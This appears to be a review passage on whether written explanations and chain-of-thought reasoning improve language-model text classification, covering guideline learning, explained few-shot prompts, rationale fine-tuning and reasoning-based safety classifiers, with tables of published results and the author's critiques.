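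A system can store general rules derived from its mistakes instead of explanations of single items. Pang, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested this on SemEval with GPT-3.5 in *Guideline Learning for In-Context Information Extraction*. The model classifies labelled sentences, and the system writes a rule whenever the model is wrong. One rule came from a sentence about something put inside the upper part of a rock. It assigns such phrases to Entity-Destination rather than Content-Container, because the annotators' manual gives verbs of motion priority.

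To classify a new sentence, the system first has the model restate it in general terms, with specific names replaced by categories, and then retrieves the rules closest in meaning. Each rule also has a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{N_{\text{hit}}-N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{retrieved}}}$$

The system scores each rule by taking the number of correct answers in which the model cited it, subtracting the number of wrong ones, and dividing by the number of times the rule was retrieved. A rule retrieved ten times and cited in five correct answers and two wrong ones scores (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The system deletes rules that score below a threshold.

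Rules from 500 random labelled sentences raised F1 on 1,000 test sentences from 63.0 to 65.8. Rules from the 500 sentences on which the model was least certain raised it to 66.9. Differences of this size could be chance with 1,000 test items, but the rules also raised F1 on all four kinds of financial event that the team tried, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. A supervised model trained on all the SemEval labels scored 91.3.

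When a person checked a sample of the rules, over 90% of those derived from hand-made labels were precise and unambiguous. The share was about 17 points lower for rules derived from automatically assigned labels. Some rules generalised badly. For example, a sentence about homemade tomato soup yielded the rule that any food followed by another food is an Entity-Origin relation.

In this system, a rule is the generalised sentence joined to its correct label, so it is close to a retrieved labelled example with the names removed. A baseline that retrieved the original sentences would have shown whether the rewriting helps, but Pang and colleagues kept the same random examples in every prompt. Wan and colleagues got an F1 of about 80 on SemEval by retrieving thirty labelled sentences with a general similarity model. However, they used a different GPT model and drew on more than 6,500 labels, so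 the gap between the two results is weak evidence about the value of rules.

Two newer systems use written lessons without retrieval. *LearnActCoder* (2026) assigns billing codes to clinical notes. After each mistake on a labelled note, it stores the kind of error, the codes involved, an explanation and a lesson for later notes, and it merges similar lessons. Lessons about missed codes go to the model that proposes codes, and lessons about wrongly assigned codes go to a second model that checks the evidence. The cheat-sheet system has GPT-4.1 condense many solved examples into one written summary, which it uses for every new item. Even when the examples had no explanations, the summary largely matched the performance of the full set of examples with far fewer tokens, and it did better on half of the datasets.

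## Explained examples in a language model's prompt

The retrieval systems above pick new examples for every text, usually from a store of hundreds or thousands. The simplest form of few-shot prompting uses the same handful of solved examples every time. They appear at the top of the prompt, followed by the new text, and the model's weights do not change. Writing explanations takes little work here because only a few are needed.

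*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compares three versions of an e-SNLI prompt. In one example, the premise describes a person in black trying to knock down the last pin in a game of bowling, and the prompt asks whether the hypothesis "The person is a girl" is true, false or neither. The three versions differ only in the answer that follows.

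| Version | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Neither |
| Explanation first | Because not every person is a girl, this answer is Neither. |
| Label first | Neither, because not every person is a girl. |

The model then answers the new item in the same style as the examples. After 32 examples that each give a reason and then a label, it writes a reason for the new pair and then a label.

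### Reading an explanation and writing one

The effect of explained examples is hard to interpret. They might help because the model reads good reasons, or because it then writes its own reason before choosing a label. Writing a reason first is chain of thought, which a prompt can also trigger without explained examples by asking the model to think step by step.

In the label-first version, the model writes its label before its explanation. If it always outputs its most probable next word, nothing it writes afterward can change the label, so any gain over the labels-only prompt must come from the explanations in the prompt, not from the model writing its own.

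*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) reports an extreme case. Five models had to imitate a logistic regression, which multiplies eight numbers by eight weights, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total is positive. The prompt contained five solved examples, with explanations that listed every weight and kept a running total. On 200 test inputs, the models were right between 45.5% and 51.5% of the time when they had to answer directly, about the same as guessing, and at least 99% of the time when they wrote out the calculation before answering. The prompt contained the same information in both cases, so the whole gain came from writing out the calculation.

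Most text classification needs far less calculation, so the gap should be smaller there. But a study that compares labels-only prompts with explanation-first prompts measures both effects together.

### Early tests on large models

In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote explanations for examples from 40 varied tasks and put each one after the example's answer in the prompt. They compared these with controls such as the same words in scrambled order, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations of other examples. The real explanations helped more than these controls, so the benefit came from the link between an example and its own explanation. Only large models benefited, though. Explanations tuned on a small validation set helped considerably more than untuned ones, but tuning uses extra labels.

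Ye and Durrett's results are less encouraging. They tested OPT and GPT-3, which were trained only to predict text, and two later OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. Besides e-SNLI, they used a synthetic task with questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?", which require combining two sentences from a short passage. The table gives accuracy averaged over three to five random sets of examples.

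| Model | e-SNLI, labels only | e-SNLI, label first | e-SNLI, explanation first | Synthetic, labels only | Synthetic, label first | Synthetic, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |

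On e-SNLI, writing the explanation before the answer lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 15 points. It raised text-davinci-002's by 6.5 points, but with a standard deviation of 7.6 across sets of examples. On a third dataset, which asks questions about a group of paragraphs, some of them misleading, writing the explanation first raised all four models' accuracy by 2.9 to 5.0 points.

The label-first columns show that reading the explanations helped little. Across the four models and three datasets, label-first prompts beat labels-only prompts by an average of 0.7 points, but they did worse in seven of the twelve comparisons. The one large gain was text-davinci-002's 9.1 points on the synthetic task. Each test set had only 250 items, so every score has a margin of error of about six points, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

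Ye and Durrett also checked whether the models' explanations were true to the passage and whether they supported the answer. When InstructGPT answered before explaining on the synthetic task, 95% of its explanations supported the answer but only 52% were true to the passage. In one case, the model answered that Tiffany calls a governor and explained that she calls Nicholas, who is a governor, although the passage describes Nicholas as a musician.

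These false explanations were useful because they usually came with wrong answers. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each question and took the first whose explanation matched the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

On e-SNLI, where the truth of an explanation is hard to check, one study measured the share of an explanation's words that also appear in the premise. A small linear model then combined this share with InstructGPT's probabilities for the three labels. With 128 labelled pairs, 32 of which had explanations, this method reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the same adjustment without the overlap score. An equivalent adjustment of the labels-only prompt reached 63.9%, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same 128 labels reached 54.9%. So InstructGPT's explanations were more useful for judging when to distrust its answers than for improving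 them.

### Six datasets and four newer models

The widest recent comparison is *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, by researchers including Dhaini, Vladika and Kasneci. Their earlier experiments attached an explanation to each item being classified, which risked leaking its label. In this paper, only the examples in the prompt have explanations, and the prompt already shows their labels.

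The team tested GPT-4o mini, two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Each prompt had six examples, chosen from items that the model had got wrong without examples. Besides e-SNLI and ECQA, the datasets were:

- SNARKS, which asks which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic
- Boolean expressions, such as "not ( True ) and ( True )", to mark as true or false
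- Causal judgement, which asks whether a typical person would say that someone caused an outcome
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The explanations came from human annotators (for ECQA and e-SNLI only), the tested model, or an external model (GPT-4o mini or o3-mini). The models that wrote explanations received the correct answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tested models and five runs.

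| Dataset | No examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Labelled examples | Human explanations | Self-written | From GPT-4o mini | From o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
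| Causal judgement | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Compared with labelled examples, the best explanations added 22.7 points on SNARKS and 24.5 on Boolean expressions, but only 0.8 on ECQA and 0.2 on e-SNLI. Even these small gains are overstated, because each one uses the best of four sources of explanations. The datasets are also small. e-SNLI had 168 items, which left 162 for testing, so the margin of error for one model in one run is about seven points.

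The two large gains are on SNARKS and Boolean expressions, where asking for a chain of thought, with no examples, had already added 18.6 and 29.0 points. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the same request changed accuracy by less than half a point. The prompts with explanations from external models told the tested model to write an explanation and then its answer, whereas the labelled examples showed only answers. Much of the gain probably comes from this difference.

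The study did not test labelled examples combined with an instruction to reason first, which would have been a better baseline. The closest substitute is chain of thought without examples. Prompts with o3-mini's explanations beat chain of thought alone by 6.2 points on SNARKS and 11.0 on Boolean expressions, but most of that lead comes from Mistral, the weakest model. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 74.6% on SNARKS and from 44.9% to 80.0% on Boolean expressions. Since 44.9% is worse than guessing, some of Mistral's answers may have been in a format that the scoring did not recognise. The larger Llama did slightly better with chain of thought alone on both tasks (89.7% against 88.6%, and 98.9% against 98.5%).

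*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where explained examples no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly made their output follow the expected format. Weaker models may still benefit.

The results for self-written explanations also fit this account. The instruction in that condition asked for the answer first and a three-step explanation afterwards, but the examples put the explanation first. In the prompts that the paper prints, the larger Llama answered first on an ECQA question, while the smaller one explained first on a Boolean expression, which suggests that models handled this conflict differently. On SNARKS, self-written explanations scored 55.6%, below labelled examples and more than 24 points below either external source. Some of that gap may come from models answering before reasoning rather than from worse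 explanations.

### Which explanations to put in the prompt

On e-SNLI, explanations from o3-mini lowered average accuracy by 11.6 points compared with labelled examples, and the larger Llama's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 43.5%. The cause may be the prompt used to generate the explanations, which told o3-mini not to reveal or hint at the label. That rule makes sense when a classifier reads an explanation of the item it has to label, but in a solved example it removes the connection between the reason and the answer.

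One neutral pair has the premise "A man dressed for cooler weather blows leaves" and the odd hypothesis "A man for cooler weather." o3-mini wrote that the hypothesis highlights a detail the premise describes more fully. This doesn't explain why the label is neutral and not entailment.

The human explanation of this pair is no better, since its writer claimed that the two descriptions are the same, which would make the label entailment. Mistakes like this can get into the instructions for a whole system. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, which found that explained examples help on inputs designed to mislead a model, used three human explanations to show another model how to write more. One of them explains an example about a man who jumps off his skateboard at the top of a cement ramp. The hypothesis repeats this almost word for word, yet the label is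 neutral, on the grounds that he could have jumped off somewhere other than a ramp. With so few explanations in a prompt, it is easy to check them all.

Human explanations gave the best average accuracy on e-SNLI, 0.2 points above labelled examples, but they raised the larger Llama's accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered Mistral's by 7.0. They were also the shortest, averaging 11 words, compared with 23 for GPT-4o mini's. Across the other datasets, longer explanations did not consistently work better.

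The team also tried choosing examples by how faithfully the model's own explanations reflected the way it reaches its answers. For one of two measures of faithfulness, the team rewrote each explanation to support a different answer and checked whether the model changed its answer when given the new version. Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point on average over choosing at random. But when the same examples were used without their explanations, accuracy rose by more, from 68.6% to 71.3% with one measure and 71.1% with the other. So the gain seems to come from better examples rather than more faithful explanations. The two measures also disagreed on half of the explanations, so they can't both be good guides to faithfulness.

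### Swapped explanations

To test whether the content of explanations matters, the team kept the six examples and their labels but changed the explanations. One test gave each example the explanation of another item from the same dataset. The other used explanations from a different dataset, so Boolean expressions came with explanations of sarcasm, and SNARKS items with explanations of Boolean logic. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the reported differences. The matched and swapped columns average the results for explanations from GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and the last column uses explanations from only one of these models for each dataset.

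| Dataset | Same examples, labels only | Matched explanations | Swapped within the dataset | From another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80 | 77 | 70 | 69 |
| e-SNLI | 74 | 73 | 59 | 63 |
| SNARKS | 61 | 80 | 76 | 69 |
| Boolean | 73 | 92 | 79 | 82 |

On SNARKS and Boolean expressions, prompts with explanations about the wrong subject still scored eight or nine points higher than prompts with labels alone. An explanation of sarcasm contains no information about Boolean logic, so this gain almost certainly comes from the model writing its own explanation before answering. On Boolean expressions, the irrelevant explanations did about as well as chain of thought without examples.

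On these two tasks, scores were another 10 or 11 points higher with matched explanations than with irrelevant ones, so content matters too. But this difference combines the benefit of good explanations with the harm of nonsensical ones. In one published case, the larger Llama read examples with explanations from e-SNLI before answering an ECQA question about sanctions against a school. It wrote that a woman was travelling and checking her baggage, then chose the wrong answer.

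Swapping explanations within a dataset can do even more damage because an explanation may contradict the label it's paired with. In the Boolean prompts, some explanations conclude that an expression is true just before the example gives the answer as false. That may be why the swapped Boolean explanations worked slightly worse than the ones about sarcasm.

On e-SNLI and ECQA, mismatched explanations lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points compared with labels alone, while matched ones did no better than labels. Lampinen and colleagues' control is a better test of whether reading explanations helps, because their models gave the answer before any explanation and so could not be misled by their own irrelevant reasoning.

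Earlier work found that random labels in a prompt's examples barely reduce accuracy, which suggests that models mostly use the examples to learn the format. But in *In-Context Fixation* (2026), accuracy fell to 12% or less when all the examples had the same label. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models with up to 8 billion parameters gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability. The examples seem to determine the set of answers the model chooses from, even when they teach it nothing about which one is right. Explanations in a prompt probably set the form of the model's reasoning in much the same way.

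### Human explanations that made a stronger model worse

Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, found that the same explanations can help one model and hurt another. The task was to decide whether one concept is required for another. For example, verbal communication is required for mentoring, but written communication is not. Four annotators labelled 973 pairs of concepts and at first agreed unanimously on only 22% of them. They then met to settle the rest and wrote 314 explanations of their decisions.

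About a third of the pairs, roughly 320, served as the test set. An automatic optimiser first turned a one-sentence instruction into a prompt of about 40 sentences. The researchers then added ten examples with explanations, written either by the annotators or by a language model. The table gives F1 scores for three of Anthropic's Claude models, one tested with and without long reasoning before its answer.

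| Model | Instructions only | Plus ten human-explained examples | Plus ten model-explained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44 | 52 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 79 | 89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 68 | 83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 87 | 66 | 81 |

Human explanations raised the two older models' scores by 8 and 6 points and lowered the newest model's by 18 and 21. With a test set of this size, the gains are close to what chance could produce, but the losses are far larger.

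Itoku and colleagues did not test ten labelled examples without explanations, so the examples themselves could have caused the losses. The annotators wrote their explanations while resolving disagreements, so the examples may have been unusually difficult or ambiguous. The human explanations may also have shortened the model's reasoning. The optimised instructions called for a detailed step-by-step analysis, but the printed human explanation is one sentence, that mentoring requires people to share knowledge and give feedback through speech. A model that copied this style would reason less than instructed. The model-written explanation of the same pair is a five-part checklist that includes whether mentoring could succeed without speech.

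The researchers conclude that model-written explanations are better than human ones, but the comparison favours the model. The optimiser generated six candidate explanations for each example and used validation data to choose the best, while the human explanations were not selected this way. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with ten model-explained examples than with instructions alone. It clearly passed that score only with many more examples, reaching 95 with 300 model-explained examples and 97 with 200 examples and long reasoning. Those prompts also contained hundreds of extra labels, and without a labels-only version we can't tell how much the explanations added.

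*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar trade-off when models judged how well medical papers report their trials. With one example in the prompt, a human explanation worked better than a generated one. Five examples with generated explanations worked best, because generating explanations made it possible to include more examples.

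## Writing out the reasons before giving the label

Much of the gain from explained examples in a prompt seems to come from the reasoning the model then writes. Developers can also get that reasoning by telling the model to think step by step, or by fine-tuning it on texts whose explanations come before their labels. For the baby item, the model might write that the premise doesn't mention the baby's hair, and then answer "neutral".

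The label then depends on which explanation the model happens to write. If $r$ stands for an explanation, the probability of label $y$ for text $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

No program can add up every possible explanation, so a model usually writes one and then gives the most probable label given that explanation. Some systems sample several explanations and take a majority vote. Suppose a model writes a sound explanation for 80% of texts, and gets 95% of the labels right after a sound explanation but only 30% after an unsound one. Its accuracy is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.3$, or 82%. If the same model scores 85% when it answers directly, explaining first lowers its accuracy by three percentage points. Using explanations only as training targets avoids this risk. An explanation written from the text alone adds no information, so it can help only by making the label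 easier to compute.

### Arithmetic and logic gain most

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this small difference as an improvement, because writing out reasoning takes more computation. A fair baseline would use the same amount of computation on direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

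They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought added up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but little or nothing on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues split mathematics problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution, which means solving them. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, and a model that wrote the equations and passed them to a solver program did better still. Most text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, has no execution step. In the published results, chain of thought did help on a few classification datasets, including one of legal arguments and one about whether a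 writer is committed to a claim. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most had to be told to reason, whereas some newer ones have learned to reason at length.

### Seven ways to reason in a prompt

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models, using only text classification. The abstract mentions ten models, but the paper lists nine, four small and five large, the newest from December 2025. None was fine-tuned on the tasks. The table gives averages of the published macro-F1 scores (the mean F1 over all the labels) for direct answers and for ordinary chain of thought.

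| Task | Small models, direct | Small models, chain of thought | Large models, direct | Large models, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 79.4 | 73.2 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.0 | 91.5 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Irony in tweets | 55.3 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 43.6 | 51.1 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

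Chain of thought changed the large models' average by at most 1.3 points. The small models gained about eight points on average on irony and sarcasm, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning helps with indirect meaning. But those gains come from only two of the four models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which did very poorly when they answered directly. On the yes-or-no sarcasm task, their direct answers were right 29% and 32% of the time, so reversing every answer would have given 71% and 68%. Reasoning seems to have corrected a strong bias towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't have this bias, lost eight points on irony and ten on sarcasm.

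A few labelled examples can fix the same weakness with less computation. On AG News, four examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning from 78.3 to 86.0. Reasoning alone raised it to 83.9, and the two together to 85.0. On sarcasm, the examples raised its score without reasoning by ten points to 42.3, still far below the 63.1 it reached with both. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, adding reasoning to the four examples gained about two points on irony and sarcasm and at most 0.2 on the other three tasks.

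Guo and colleagues also tested five more elaborate strategies. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes a vote. Tree of thoughts explores several partial lines of reasoning and pursues the most promising. Graph of thoughts can also merge these lines. Bagging of cues collects separate observations in no particular order, then combines the answers they suggest. Long chain of thought allows up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning instead of 512. The table shows the average number of tokens per run and the average macro-F1 over the five tasks.

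| Strategy | GPT-5.2, tokens | GPT-5.2, F1 | Qwen3-8B, tokens | Qwen3-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81,667 | 87.3 | 71,938 | 65.8 |
| Chain of thought | 170,244 | 87.1 | 123,828 | 73.9 |
| Self-consistency | 1,058,046 | 87.7 | 581,748 | 78.0 |
| Tree of thoughts | 1,404,805 | 88.0 | 2,191,753 | 69.4 |
| Long chain of thought | 298,577 | 89.0 | – | 78.3 |

Self-consistency raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.4 points over direct answers but used 13 times as many tokens. Long chain of thought raised it by 1.7 points with less than four times the tokens. Long chain of thought also raised DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 by 7 to 13 points on irony and sarcasm, but lowered Qwen3-Max by 3.5 points on irony. Tree of thoughts gave inconsistent results, cutting GPT-4o mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0 but giving Qwen3-8B its best results on both tweet tasks.

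The published efficiency figures imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash used about 190,000 tokens to answer AG News without being asked to reason, while Kimi-K2 used about 7,000. Gemini probably reasoned anyway, so its results are weak evidence about the value of reasoning.

### Fine-tuning on explanations that come first

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that reasons poorly still does, but fine-tuning could teach it to reason better. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* is the broadest test of this on classification, covering 18 tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training examples, and the team kept only the explanations that led to the right answer. The team trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B to write the explanation and then the answer, and another to give only the answer. At test time, each model answered every question ten times, and the team used its most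 frequent answer.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets and improved on two sets of science exam questions. It fell on eleven of the other twelve tasks, which included sentiment, news topics, paraphrases, entailment and word meanings.

These losses were hard to remove. They appeared again on some tasks with three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and with explanations written by two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini. A search over learning rates and training lengths cut the loss on pairs of questions from the website Quora from 9.2 points to 4.7. Bad training data is not an obvious cause, since GPT-4o checked 360 of the explanations and judged all but one helpful.

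The team also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Here a model's confidence is the share of its ten answers that agree. To measure the error, the team sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

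Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0=0.09$.

Explaining first reduced the calibration error on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five where it helped most, the error averaged 0.506 for the label-only models and 0.059 for the models that explained first. Before fine-tuning, the same LLaMA model had an error of 0.122 with examples in its prompt.

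Changes in calibration closely followed changes in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that is always almost certain has a calibration error of about one minus its accuracy, so higher accuracy alone reduces the error. But the fitted line suggests a separate benefit, since calibration error still fell by about 0.046 where accuracy did not change, and rose only where accuracy dropped by more than six points.

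### Which tasks gain

The team suspected that harder tasks gain more from explanations, and tried three measures of difficulty. The gain in accuracy had almost no correlation with the length of GPT-3.5's explanations (0.001), but it had a correlation of 0.71 with the length of LLaMA-2's own explanations and 0.93 with the accuracy of the label-only model.

The formula printed for that last relationship is

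$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}=0.8031\times\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{labels}}+0.6730$$

The plus sign must be a mistake. With it, every task would gain at least 67 points, and a task on which the label-only model already scores 90% would gain 140. The text also claims that tasks with lower accuracy gain more, and the accuracy axis of the accompanying chart runs backwards, which makes a falling line look like a rising one. With a minus sign, the formula becomes

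$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}=0.6730-0.8031\times\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{labels}}$$

This agrees with the reported results, predicting gains of more than 40 points where the label-only model scores below 34%, no change at about 84%, and a nine-point loss at 95%.

Even the corrected formula makes difficulty look more informative than it is, because label-only accuracy appears on both sides. The gain is the accuracy with explanations minus $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{labels}}$, so adding that term to both sides gives

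$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{explained}}=0.6730+0.1969\times\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{labels}}$$

The fitted line predicts accuracies between 67% and 87% for models that explained first, however well or badly the label-only model does. If they had scored the same on every task, their gains over the label-only model would have fallen exactly on a line with a slope of −1, whatever made some tasks harder. The four arithmetic datasets also lie far from the rest and probably determine much of the slope. The rule of thumb is still easy to apply, because a team can train the label-only classifier first and try explanations only if its accuracy is disappointing. However, the 84% threshold applies to one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

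### Why explaining first can hurt

To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced each explanation with meaningless filler tokens, about as many as the average explanation contained, so the model still had to write 32 to 55 tokens before its answer. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level on all three tasks tested (word meanings, Quora questions and pronouns). So the content of the explanations had lowered accuracy, rather than the delay before the answer or the extra computation.

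The content of the explanations could hurt performance in two ways, which this control does not separate. The model might write a bad explanation and then follow it, or learning to write long explanations might interfere with learning the label, as in the experiments where Shi and colleagues had to balance the two losses. Filler tokens are trivial to predict, so they remove both problems.

The team's analysis of errors favours bad explanations. It covers 100 items that the label-only model got right and the explaining model got wrong.

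| Problem with the explanation | Share of the 100 errors |
|---|---|
| Illogical | 57% |
| Sensible, but about the wrong aspect of the text | 18% |
| Only repeats the question | 23% |
| Sound, but the model drew the wrong conclusion | 2% |

In one case with an illogical explanation, the model was told that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV and was asked who wakes up late. Its explanation was that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and it chose Hunter. The sample leaves out items where the explanation corrected a wrong answer, so it shows how explanations fail but not how often.

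In other cases, the explanation was reasonable and the expected label was a matter of convention. A news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference belongs to "science and technology" in AG News, but the model reasoned that it was about a company's plans and chose "business". In a similar example from Guo and colleagues, the TREC question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" belongs under "human", but after a chain of thought one model chose "description", and the question is arguably a request for a description. A label-only model can learn such conventions from thousands of labels, while a model that reasons from general knowledge may reach a different but sensible answer.

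### Labelling harmful messages

Developers disagree most about reasoning in classifiers that screen chatbot conversations. These classifiers typically label whether a user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,500 conversations with the correct labels and had it write the reasoning. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning before the labels.

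In a second stage, the trained model answered each item several times, and Liu and colleagues collected the items that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Training on these items taught the model to prefer its correct answers, together with the reasoning that led to them. Each item had the weight

$$\alpha=1+\mathrm{Norm}(k_{\text{wrong}}-k_{\text{right}})$$

where $k$ counts the wrong and right answers, and Norm scales the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2. The hardest items therefore counted up to 1.2 times as much as an average one. The table gives the average F1 over the three kinds of label.

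| Model size (billions of parameters) | Labels only | Reasoning, then labels | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| 8 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |

Reasoning appears to add 6 to 16 points, but the label-only scores are suspicious because they fall as the models grow. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.9 when it trained on labels from only one of the four source datasets, 11 points more than with all four. Most of that drop came from refusals, where its F1 fell from 87.7 to 56.6. On harmful replies, the label-only model trained on all four datasets scored 79.8, almost the same as the model that reasoned, which scored 80.0. The baseline seems to have learned to label refusals poorly, perhaps because not all four datasets label them.

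Na trained new baselines on the same collection of conversations, which has all three labels for each item. The reasoning and label-only versions used the same data and optimiser, and each made one pass through the training set. The table gives the average F1 over three random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.4.

| Model | Reasoning, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (decoder) | 81.35 | 81.42 |
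| T5 with 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT with 395 million parameters (encoder) | – | 82.90 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning made no difference. The reasoning models in the two studies scored about the same, but Na's label-only model scored almost seven points higher than Liu and colleagues', so the studies disagree mostly about the baseline. Na also tested the published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner model, which had gone through both stages of training. It scored 82.05, so reasoning and the second stage together added at most 0.6 points.

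Liu and colleagues also trained for longer than Na, with three passes through the data plus two more in the second stage, while Na used one. Longer training might help more when a model has to learn to write reasoning than when it only learns labels, so Na's comparison may slightly favour the label-only model.

Na's case is weaker beyond the smallest Llama model. Na claims that reasoning doesn't help at 3 billion parameters, but compares the published reasoning model (82.50) only with the encoder, not with a label-only model of the same kind. Na did not test the 8-billion-parameter size, where Liu and colleagues report 84.1, about a point more than the encoder. The T5 result may come from that model's difficulty generating a label after its own text, and Na treats it only as supporting evidence.

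Na concedes several of these limits. The encoder was pretrained more recently than Llama, so its score is evidence only that a small model trained on labels alone can be enough. The experiments cover models fine-tuned to write reasoning, but not models that use tools or have a second system check their answers. Na also expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply or combine several rules, and accepts that written reasons are useful to anyone auditing a decision. The standard tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

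### Policies that the classifier has not seen

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested some of the harder cases. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled conversations, with and without reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. DeepSeek-R1 received the correct labels, so they filtered out reasoning that mentioned them. Besides the usual tests, they used two with custom policies written into the prompt. One forbids tax and financial advice, among other things. The other changes what is acceptable by setting, and may, for example, allow slurs in a game. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

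| Training and use | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Reasoning, all training items | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 training items | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained on both formats, answers directly | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained on both formats, reasons first | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard tests, reasoning added 0.9 points. The best score in the table came from a model that was trained to reason on half of its items and answer directly on the other half, and that answered directly at test time. This looks like a benefit of using explanations as training targets.

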